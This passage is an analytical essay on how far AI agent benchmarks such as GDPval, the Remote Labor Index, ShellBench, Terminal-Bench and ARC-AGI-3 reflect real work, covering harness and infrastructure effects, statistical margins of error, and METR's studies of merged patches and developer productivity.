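For GDPval, OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. Experienced professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work. The public set has five tasks for each of the 44 occupations, so a plain average gives small and large occupations equal weight. It also gives a rare duty as much weight as a daily one if experts wrote a task about each. So although GDPval covers important occupations, its score does not estimate the share of their work that an agent can do.

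The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The payment is strong evidence that someone wanted the work. But freelance projects are an unusual part of the economy, with a lot of design, video, audio and architecture. The index also excludes projects that required teamwork or talking with the client, as many ordinary jobs do.

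### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both meant to measure economically valuable work, but in late 2025 the best agents seemed close to professionals on the first and failed almost every project on the second. On GDPval, reviewers judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, or about 6 of 240.

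Projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven hours for a GDPval task. Suppose an agent does each seven-hour stretch of work acceptably 48% of the time, and a project fails if any stretch fails. A 29-hour project has about four such stretches, so the agent would complete it with probability $0.48^4$, or about 5%, which is not far from the 2.5% reported in the Remote Labor Index.

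But a few very long projects pull up the average. Half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. By the same calculation, an agent should complete at least 30% of these, which alone would give it a score of about 15% on the whole benchmark. Project length can explain a good part of the gap, but not most of the drop to 2.5%, unless the causes of failure on long projects also affect short ones.

One such cause is the type of file required. A typical GDPval task requires a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which agents can produce by writing text or code. A Remote Labor Index project may require an animated video, a 3D model of a product or a set of building plans, so the agent has to operate specialized software and check how the result looks or sounds. Common reasons for failure on the Remote Labor Index included corrupt files, missing parts and amateurish quality.

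Supplied context probably explains less of this gap, because both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give agents a written brief and the files they need, and neither lets them discuss the work with a client. A benchmark with sparser instructions would be harder, since OpenAI found that giving models more context improved their results on GDPval.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ more in how they judge whether work is acceptable. GDPval's reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, so an agent can win with work that still needs correction if the professional's version is no better. The Remote Labor Index asks whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. A client might like most of an agent's video and still refuse to pay for it because the last minute has no sound.

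The two published scores are not enough to work out exactly how much of the gap each cause explains. A useful experiment would be to ask GDPval's reviewers, for the same work, which version they prefer and whether they would accept the agent's version as delivered. If they accepted the agent's version about as often as they preferred it, the difference in standards would explain less of the gap than the difference in projects.

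Scores on both benchmarks have risen since. In May 2026, Li and colleagues put GDPval scores above 70% and described the benchmark as approaching saturation. In October, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety said that the best result on the Remote Labor Index had reached about 20%, up from 2.5%. The early result is therefore no longer a good guide to what agents can do, although the best agent still fails about four in five of the freelance projects.

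### Choosing tasks that people want to delegate

JobBench selects duties that workers want to delegate, but only those that an agent could do digitally and whose results a grader could check. Its tasks often give the agent more material to sort out than GDPval's do. For example, one GDPval task for a technical sales representative is to revise a quotation using the pricing and freight information provided. The JobBench counterpart is to write a full response to a request for bids, using a site survey, internal prices, a product catalogue and a competitor's quote, and to verify certifications. Assembling and checking this material is a large part of the job, and GDPval's version leaves out much of it.

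Li and colleagues compared models on both benchmarks and report scores above 70% on GDPval, below 40% on JobBench's main set, and in between on an easier set that needs no web search. This fits the idea that GDPval's tidy instructions make tasks easier, but the scores also measure different things. JobBench awards points for a chain of reasoning only if the agent meets every criterion in it. An agent that reaches the right recommendation but skips a required check gets no points for that chain, while a GDPval reviewer might still prefer its report.

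JobBench's material is also less varied than its range of occupations suggests. Of its 502 reference files, 430 are tables, text files or PDFs, and only 10 are PNG images. An agent can therefore do well in the arts and media category, which includes reporters, without being able to edit a video. The Remote Labor Index would test video editing under much the same category.

Selecting tasks by preference limits what we can conclude from a score. If accountants want help with reconciling records but not with advising clients, JobBench will contain more reconciliation tasks, even if advising takes up most of their week. A high score would be good news for accountants who want to delegate reconciliation, but it wouldn't show that an agent could do most of an accountant's job. Li and colleagues say the benchmark is about enhancing workers instead of replacing them. The choice of tasks can't guarantee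 that, because employers decide whether to use the time saved for better work or to cut staff.

### Workflows and wage estimates

*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the benchmark's tasks. They learned about a field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself, then drew ideas from online discussions and their own work. They built the files and applications that each task needed, and a second annotator reviewed every proposal.

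The makers also interviewed practitioners, which produced good tasks but was too expensive to do often. Questionnaires were cheap but yielded few usable tasks, partly because people struggled to judge how complex a task should be. Tasks proposed by a language model tended to combine unrelated steps. Trained annotators were a reasonable compromise, but someone who has learned accounting software from tutorials may not know which parts of the job take accountants the most time.

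The result resembles connected office work more closely than most earlier desktop benchmarks do. About 65% of the tasks require at least two applications or services, and information in one often affects what the agent should do in another. But only 10 of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working, and only 6 test whether it asks the user for help at the right time. Interaction is still neglected, though less completely than in the O\*NET mapping.

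The paper estimates the benchmark's economic coverage by linking tasks to families of occupations and using those families' total wages as a proxy for their contribution to GDP. By this measure, document preparation has the largest share, at 23.8%, followed by software and database work at 17.8% and financial and operational analysis at 16.3%. The distribution by task count is different, with over 40% of tasks in either research and education or creative production.

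These percentages don't mean that an agent with a perfect score could do that much of the economy's work. Suppose an occupation has a wage bill of \$10 billion, and its workers spend 1% of their time preparing a certain type of report. A benchmark task based on that report is linked to the full \$10 billion in wages, but workers earn only \$100 million of that for time spent on such reports. Estimating the smaller figure requires knowing how workers divide their time. An occupation-level wage estimate is useful for checking that a benchmark isn't confined to low-value work, but it has the same weakness as counting a category as covered after one task.

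### From ten million requests to 100 tasks

ShellBench is the benchmark most closely connected to what users ask agents to do. Koc and colleagues started with 10,456,576 requests from users of personal assistants who had agreed to share them for research. They grouped similar requests automatically and took the 250 largest groups. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each group and judged whether they belonged together, which left 233 groups. The model then described a typical situation for each group, and developers built the benchmark's 100 tasks from these descriptions.

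The ten million requests therefore determined only the subjects of the tasks. Developers invented the user's files, emails and applications, with a median of 188 files per task. Four people other than its author then reviewed each task, and automated checks assessed its realism, fairness and difficulty. These steps probably removed many bad tasks, but they also gave the developers and reviewers a lot of influence over how hard the benchmark is.

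The proportions are uncertain too. If each task comes from one group, at least 133 of the 233 groups have no task. Koc and colleagues don't describe weighting tasks by how often people make each type of request, so a task from a very large group may count the same as one from a much smaller group. Starting with the largest groups leaves out unusual requests, and the people who shared their data were told not to disclose private information, which may have removed some medical or financial requests. Outsiders can't recalculate the weights because the original data is private. All the tasks are personal errands, so ShellBench can't fill the gaps in coverage of management or legal work.

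The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts. Whether users would see a similar success rate depends on what they consider a success. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that all the guests can reach, afford and eat at. One restaurant looks open on a saved web page, but an email says it has a private event that evening. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%), but only 152 attempts (29%) passed. Most of the rest failed only because the agent didn't name all the files that supported the choice.

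The instruction does ask for those files, so the failures are real. But 77 of the 100 tasks require the agent to name sources in some way, and it seems unlikely that three-quarters of everyday requests do. When Koc and colleagues removed the source requirements from the grading, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. The original score is more relevant to a user who plans to check the agent's reasoning, while the higher one is probably more accurate for someone who only wants to know where to have dinner.

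## How much do test conditions and chance change a score?

A pass rate depends on the harness and the resource budget as well as the model. If testers change the harness or the time limit, the same model's score can move by more than the gap between the leading models. Even if they change nothing, a second run usually gives a slightly different score.

### Slow agents and incapable agents

More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time, according to Buchanan and colleagues. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's harness. The two harnesses ran different models, so these figures don't show which harness is slower.

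An agent that runs out of time might have finished if given longer, or it might never have finished. To find out, Buchanan and colleagues gave some of the agents up to 32 times the standard limit. At that maximum, the shortest limit rises from ten minutes to more than five hours, and the longest from about three hours to more than four days, though an agent can stop as soon as it finishes.

This experiment closed most of GPT-5.4's 20-point gap between Codex and Terminus-2. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5 (only four or five tasks out of 89), so its lower score in Terminus-2 was also mostly due to slowness.

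A pass rate at one time limit mixes an agent's speed with the range of tasks it can eventually do. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, solved more tasks as the limit rose but leveled off below the larger models. GLM 5.1, from Z.ai, solved a large share of the tasks on a much smaller budget than the other agents needed. GPT-5.4 also eventually solved a large share, but used more tokens.

A tight limit is still the right test for a user in a hurry, such as someone whose website is down. Users also pay for tokens, so an agent that needs ten times as many may not be worth using. But the people who wrote Terminal-Bench's tasks set the limits based on their own use of resources, not on any user's patience or budget. Buchanan and colleagues call a fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point". Reporting the pass rate at several limits would be more useful, because readers could pick the limit closest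 to their own.

The unit of the limit also matters, because a limit in seconds makes the score depend partly on how busy the model's servers are, while a limit in tokens or dollars doesn't. A benchmark should use seconds if its readers care about waiting time, and dollars if they care about cost.

### Memory and processors

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a similar problem with computer hardware. The company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its cluster. Anthropic's system stopped a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

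Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The score rose by 6 points overall. Up to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 because the agent could use methods that had needed too many resources before.

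In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A strict memory limit favors the second approach, and someone who works on a small machine might want that. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, giving agents five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

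Anthropic concludes that readers should be skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it comes from experiments on Anthropic's own models and two coding benchmarks. Scores can differ by much more than 3 points between harnesses.

### Harnesses and hosts

Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. Weaker models tend to depend more on a good harness.

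With open models, the hosting company can matter even more. Epoch AI tested the same models at different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question science quiz. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at some hosts and under 40% at others. Some hosts refused requests when busy, cut answers short, or allowed fewer tokens than advertised. One ignored the setting for how much the model should reason.

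These results exaggerate the usual problem, because Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. It normally resolves such errors before publishing an evaluation. But the experiment shows how inaccurate a score can be when nobody checks the run for errors. Hosts were also worse at serving new models, whose scores people most want to see.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

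The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results, published on the same day, for the model in two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
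|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built. It keeps the model's private reasoning between steps and summarizes a long history so that the model can continue.

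The harness changes Astra's score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort would seem to matter a great deal to someone who tested Astra only in the Standard harness, but hardly at all to someone who used only the adapter.

OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

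### A common harness or the developer's own?

ARC Prize argues for a common harness mainly because it makes scores comparable. It also wants to measure the model itself, not the skill of the people who built the software around it. The Decoder reports an experiment that supports this concern. With a hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

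That is a strong argument against harnesses built for particular games, but not against the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for any game. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings people get in its products. Using the same harness for every model can also be unfair. A harness that discards earlier reasoning handicaps a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than a model trained to write good notes.

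Both kinds of score are useful, but they aren't comparable with each other. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web did this too, as it admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement over 7.8%.

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to see what is possible at the frontier. It warns that adjusting the harness for each model can turn into tuning for the benchmark. For a company choosing a product, though, the developer's own harness is the natural choice, because that is what the company will be buying.

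Some indirect evidence suggests that rankings hold up better than scores when the harness changes. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight benchmarks and used results from some harnesses to choose a smaller set of tasks. For agents in a harness not used to choose the tasks, the best small set put about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark, but predicted their scores much less accurately. The study didn't move the same models from one harness to another, so it doesn't rule out that a poor harness could cause large reversals in ranking.

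### How wide is the margin of error?

Even when testers fix all these conditions, a score depends on chance, both in which tasks the benchmark contains and in how each attempt goes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. If an agent attempts *n* tasks once each and passes a share *p* of them, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is

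$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. A score of 70% on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points and a margin of about ±9.5 points. The same score on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, has a margin of about ±4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

This assumes that the tasks are independent, so related tasks, such as near-duplicates from one template, make the true margin wider. In Miller's example, MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating these as 2,500 separate questions gives a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the translations of each problem gives 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 repositories, so ±4 is probably too narrow.

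### Comparing agents task by task

Comparing two agents by the separate margins on their scores makes the difference look less certain than it is. Suppose agent A passes 350 of 500 tasks (70%) and agent B passes 330 (66%). Treating the scores as unrelated gives a margin of ±5.8 points on the 4-point difference, so it seems A's lead could easily be luck.

But both agents attempted the same tasks. If the benchmark happened to include many hard ones, that lowered both scores and says nothing about which agent is better. Only the tasks on which they differ matter for the comparison. Suppose both pass 310 tasks and both fail 130, A alone passes 40, and B alone passes 20. With *d* as the difference between the two scores, the standard error of this paired comparison is

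$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(40+20)/500 - d^2}{500}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 - 0.04^2}{500}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

The margin falls to ±3 points, so A's lead is probably real. If A alone had passed 100 tasks and B alone 80, the lead would be the same but the margin would be ±5.2 points. Pairing therefore helps most when the same tasks are easy or hard for both agents, which is common. It needs no extra runs, only the results for each task, which many reports leave out.

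### What repeated runs can and can't fix

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) directly measured how much chance changes a score. They ran every combination of three open models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

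Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and setting it to zero didn't remove the variation. The model should then always pick the most likely token, but small rounding differences can change which one that is. In a Django task, two runs of the same model wrote the same 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. In one harness, it cut one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

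Averaging several runs reduces this kind of luck, but it can't make up for having few tasks. If an agent attempts each of *n* tasks *K* times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \overline{\sigma^2}/K}{n},$$

where *x* is the agent's true success rate on a task, Var(*x*) is how much this rate differs between tasks, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance of a single attempt. Only the second term shrinks with more runs.

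Miller works out a case in which the chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running every task twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. With 89 such tasks, the margin of error would fall from ±10.4 points with one run to ±7.3 with four, and more runs could not bring it below ±6.

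The SWE-bench results are similar. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for a single run gives a standard error of 2.1 points, so luck in the attempts accounts for about half of the variance. Averaging over unlimited runs would narrow the margin of error from about ±4.2 points to about ±3.

A common mistake is to treat five attempts at each of 89 tasks as 445 separate tasks. In Miller's case, this would give a margin of ±4.6 points instead of the correct ±7.1.

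Repeated runs are more useful for a developer who wants to know whether a change helped on a particular benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical level of variation, it takes about 9 runs of each version to reliably detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying such figures to other benchmarks, since the variation depends on the tasks, the model and the conditions.

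Many scores come from one run because repeated runs are expensive. Ndzomga reports a median of \$3.26 per task on SWE-bench Verified, so 36 runs of all 500 tasks would cost almost \$59,000 for each version. He suggests testing only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserved the ranking, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails don't help distinguish agents.

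### At least one success or every success?

Repeated attempts can also answer different questions. Researchers write pass@*k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* for the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent passes a task in *c* out of *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

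The fractions are the shares of possible selections of *k* runs from the *m* runs that contain only failures or only successes. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on any given attempt, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

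The at-least-one figure suits work where a user can easily recognize a good result. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can let an agent try five times and keep any valid proof. The figure also suits an attacker who needs to break into a system only once. It is too optimistic for someone who can't tell which of five reports is correct. Grading errors can also inflate it, because a task counts as solved if the grader wrongly accepts any of the five attempts.

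The all-of-*k* figure suits work that an agent repeats without supervision, such as handling refund requests, where a shop wants every customer with the same problem to get the right answer. Devstral-2's drop from 63.5% to 49.1% shows how much of a score can depend on chance.

Some developers may be tempted to publish the score from their best run, which can hide unreliable performance. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, the best runs of a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both scored 0.80, but Qwen couldn't repeat that result reliably. Scores varied most between runs on long tasks that used several applications, where an early mistake can affect more of the later steps.

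### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret a score only if the report gives the conditions that could have changed it.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort, temperature, and the host or API |
| Harness | Name and version, tools, internet access, and how it handles memory |
| Budget | Limits on time, tokens and cost, and both the guaranteed and maximum memory and processors |
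| Tasks | Benchmark version, number of tasks, and any that the testers left out |
| Attempts | Number per task, and whether the score is an average, a best run, at least one success or all successes |
| Errors | Whether testers reran, discarded or failed attempts that crashed |
| Uncertainty | Standard error, grouping of related tasks, and paired differences for any comparison |

A score can depend heavily on whether crashes count as failures. In their analysis of failures, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of attempts because of infrastructure errors. If they had counted these as failures, an agent that scored 70% on the remaining attempts would have dropped to about 51%. Leaving out tasks can also change a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems.

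ARC Prize already does much of this by labeling the harness and publishing costs, model settings and replays of the games. But it reports a single run, so readers can't tell whether the difference between Astra's 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort is just chance. Its policy also caps each run at \$10,000, but every Astra run in its table cost more than \$17,000.

Anyone who revises a reported score should also explain what changed. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's launch post for Astra first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then at 78%, then at 83%. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run.

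Publishing the result of every attempt at every task would be the most useful addition. Readers could then calculate the margins of error themselves, compare two agents task by task, and leave out any task that later turns out to be broken.

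## Do benchmark scores predict performance in real use?

Even with good tasks, graders and test conditions, a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how useful an agent is. Checking this requires measuring the same agents both on the benchmark and on an outcome users care about, such as whether a software project accepts their code. A study of one agent can show how far the two results differ. Researchers need several agents to test whether the benchmark ranks them correctly, and several generations of agents to test whether the gap is growing.

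The study also needs a human baseline. A 40% acceptance rate for an agent's patches is poor if reviewers accept nearly all of a skilled programmer's patches, but respectable if they accept only half of them.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (software testing), which supply 95 of its 500 tasks. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any contribution, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

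For the baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68%. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points.

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests in about 58% of attempts, while the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for their own inconsistency.

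Dividing by 68% applies the correction for grading errors, $p = (q-f)/(s-f)$, to the maintainers' decisions, with *s* set to 0.68 and *f* to zero. Setting *f* to zero assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. Under that assumption, the averages above imply that about 58% of passing patches deserve to be merged. If maintainers accept one bad patch in ten, the estimate drops to about 50%.

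The baseline also has a margin of error of about ±13 points, because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. If the true baseline is between 55% and 81%, the gap is between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this with 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests rejected a valid fix. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks. If maintainers would accept a tenth of all failing patches, the gap would shrink by about 6 points.

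### Why maintainers turned down passing patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards.

Benchmark designers need to treat these cases differently. Better tests could catch a patch that doesn't fix the issue, which is a false pass. A patch that works but is hard to maintain is a true pass on SWE-bench, which only tests whether the code behaves correctly, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't close that part of the gap.

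The reasons patches were rejected varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, where the earlier model's would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks a project normally runs on each proposed change. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the acceptance rates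 may be out of date.

### The smaller study of 2025

The merge study followed a smaller one from August 2025, when METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the tests written by human programmers in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, one per issue, and judged none ready to merge.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
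|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, patches that passed had about as many faults as patches that failed. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. Its code passed all the tests and worked just like the human version. But the patch included unnecessary checks, didn't use an existing helper function, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

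Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, so the result that none was ready to merge is weaker than it sounds. In the later merge study, maintainers accepted about 39% of passing patches before the adjustment. At that rate, they would reject all four about 14% of the time. The 2025 tasks were also much bigger. Their human patches averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the merge study.

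### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

The 18 issues came from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they regularly worked on. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The slowdown surprised METR and other experts because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

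The faults METR found in the patches may explain part of this, because someone has to write the missing documentation and tests. Another likely reason is that these developers were already very fast. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR had both its contractors and its own maintainers fix issues from an internal repository, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. Going by this comparison, which covers only a handful of issues, a task that takes a contractor an hour could take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, so an agent that can do it would save the maintainer little time.

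METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit and keep people. Some developers ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't accurately measure the time spent on each task.

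Holding tasks back from a trial can distort its result. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and all of them take equally long by hand. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 17%.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it is still a good example of high benchmark scores coinciding with lower productivity.

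### Messy tasks

METR has also tried to measure what makes real work harder than benchmark tasks of the same length. It rated the tasks in its original suite on 16 features that it calls messiness factors. A task gets one point for each feature it has, such as a limited resource that the agent can use up, surroundings that change while the agent works, or early mistakes that can't be undone.

Each extra point on the messiness score lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with the rate predicted from the task's length. If two tasks take a person equally long but have messiness scores of 2 and 6, the expected success rate is about 32 percentage points lower on the second. Part of this effect may arise because METR chose features it expected to cause trouble for the models of the time.

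The suite's tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. That is outside the range of the data, so the 8-point rule can't predict how agents would do on such a task. Finding out would require testing them on it directly.

### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper is about the personas language models take on, and the other is about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 of model usage, and access to the web and to GPUs for experiments. The papers'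 original authors then graded the agents' work on the conference's scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept").

They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first ideas were similar to the original authors' own, but they tested these ideas on small data sets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped them after weak results. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

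The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The same model had solved 73% of SWE-Bench Pro in Jain's tests without access to the answers. The comparison is loose, because the harness was different and no one has established what a competent researcher would score on SWE-Bench Pro. But it suggests that a high score on well-defined programming tasks is weak evidence that an agent can choose a worthwhile experiment.

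Kirgis and colleagues didn't give a human researcher the same question and six days, so the study has no human baseline. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A narrow rejection would therefore have meant little, but scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline.

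The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team discloses this and has published the reviews and many of the records so that others can check its interpretation. It also repeated the experiment on changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw many of the same weaknesses, although this agent found a suitable real data set. Two questions are still too few to estimate how often agents would succeed at research.

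### Do rankings carry over better than scores?

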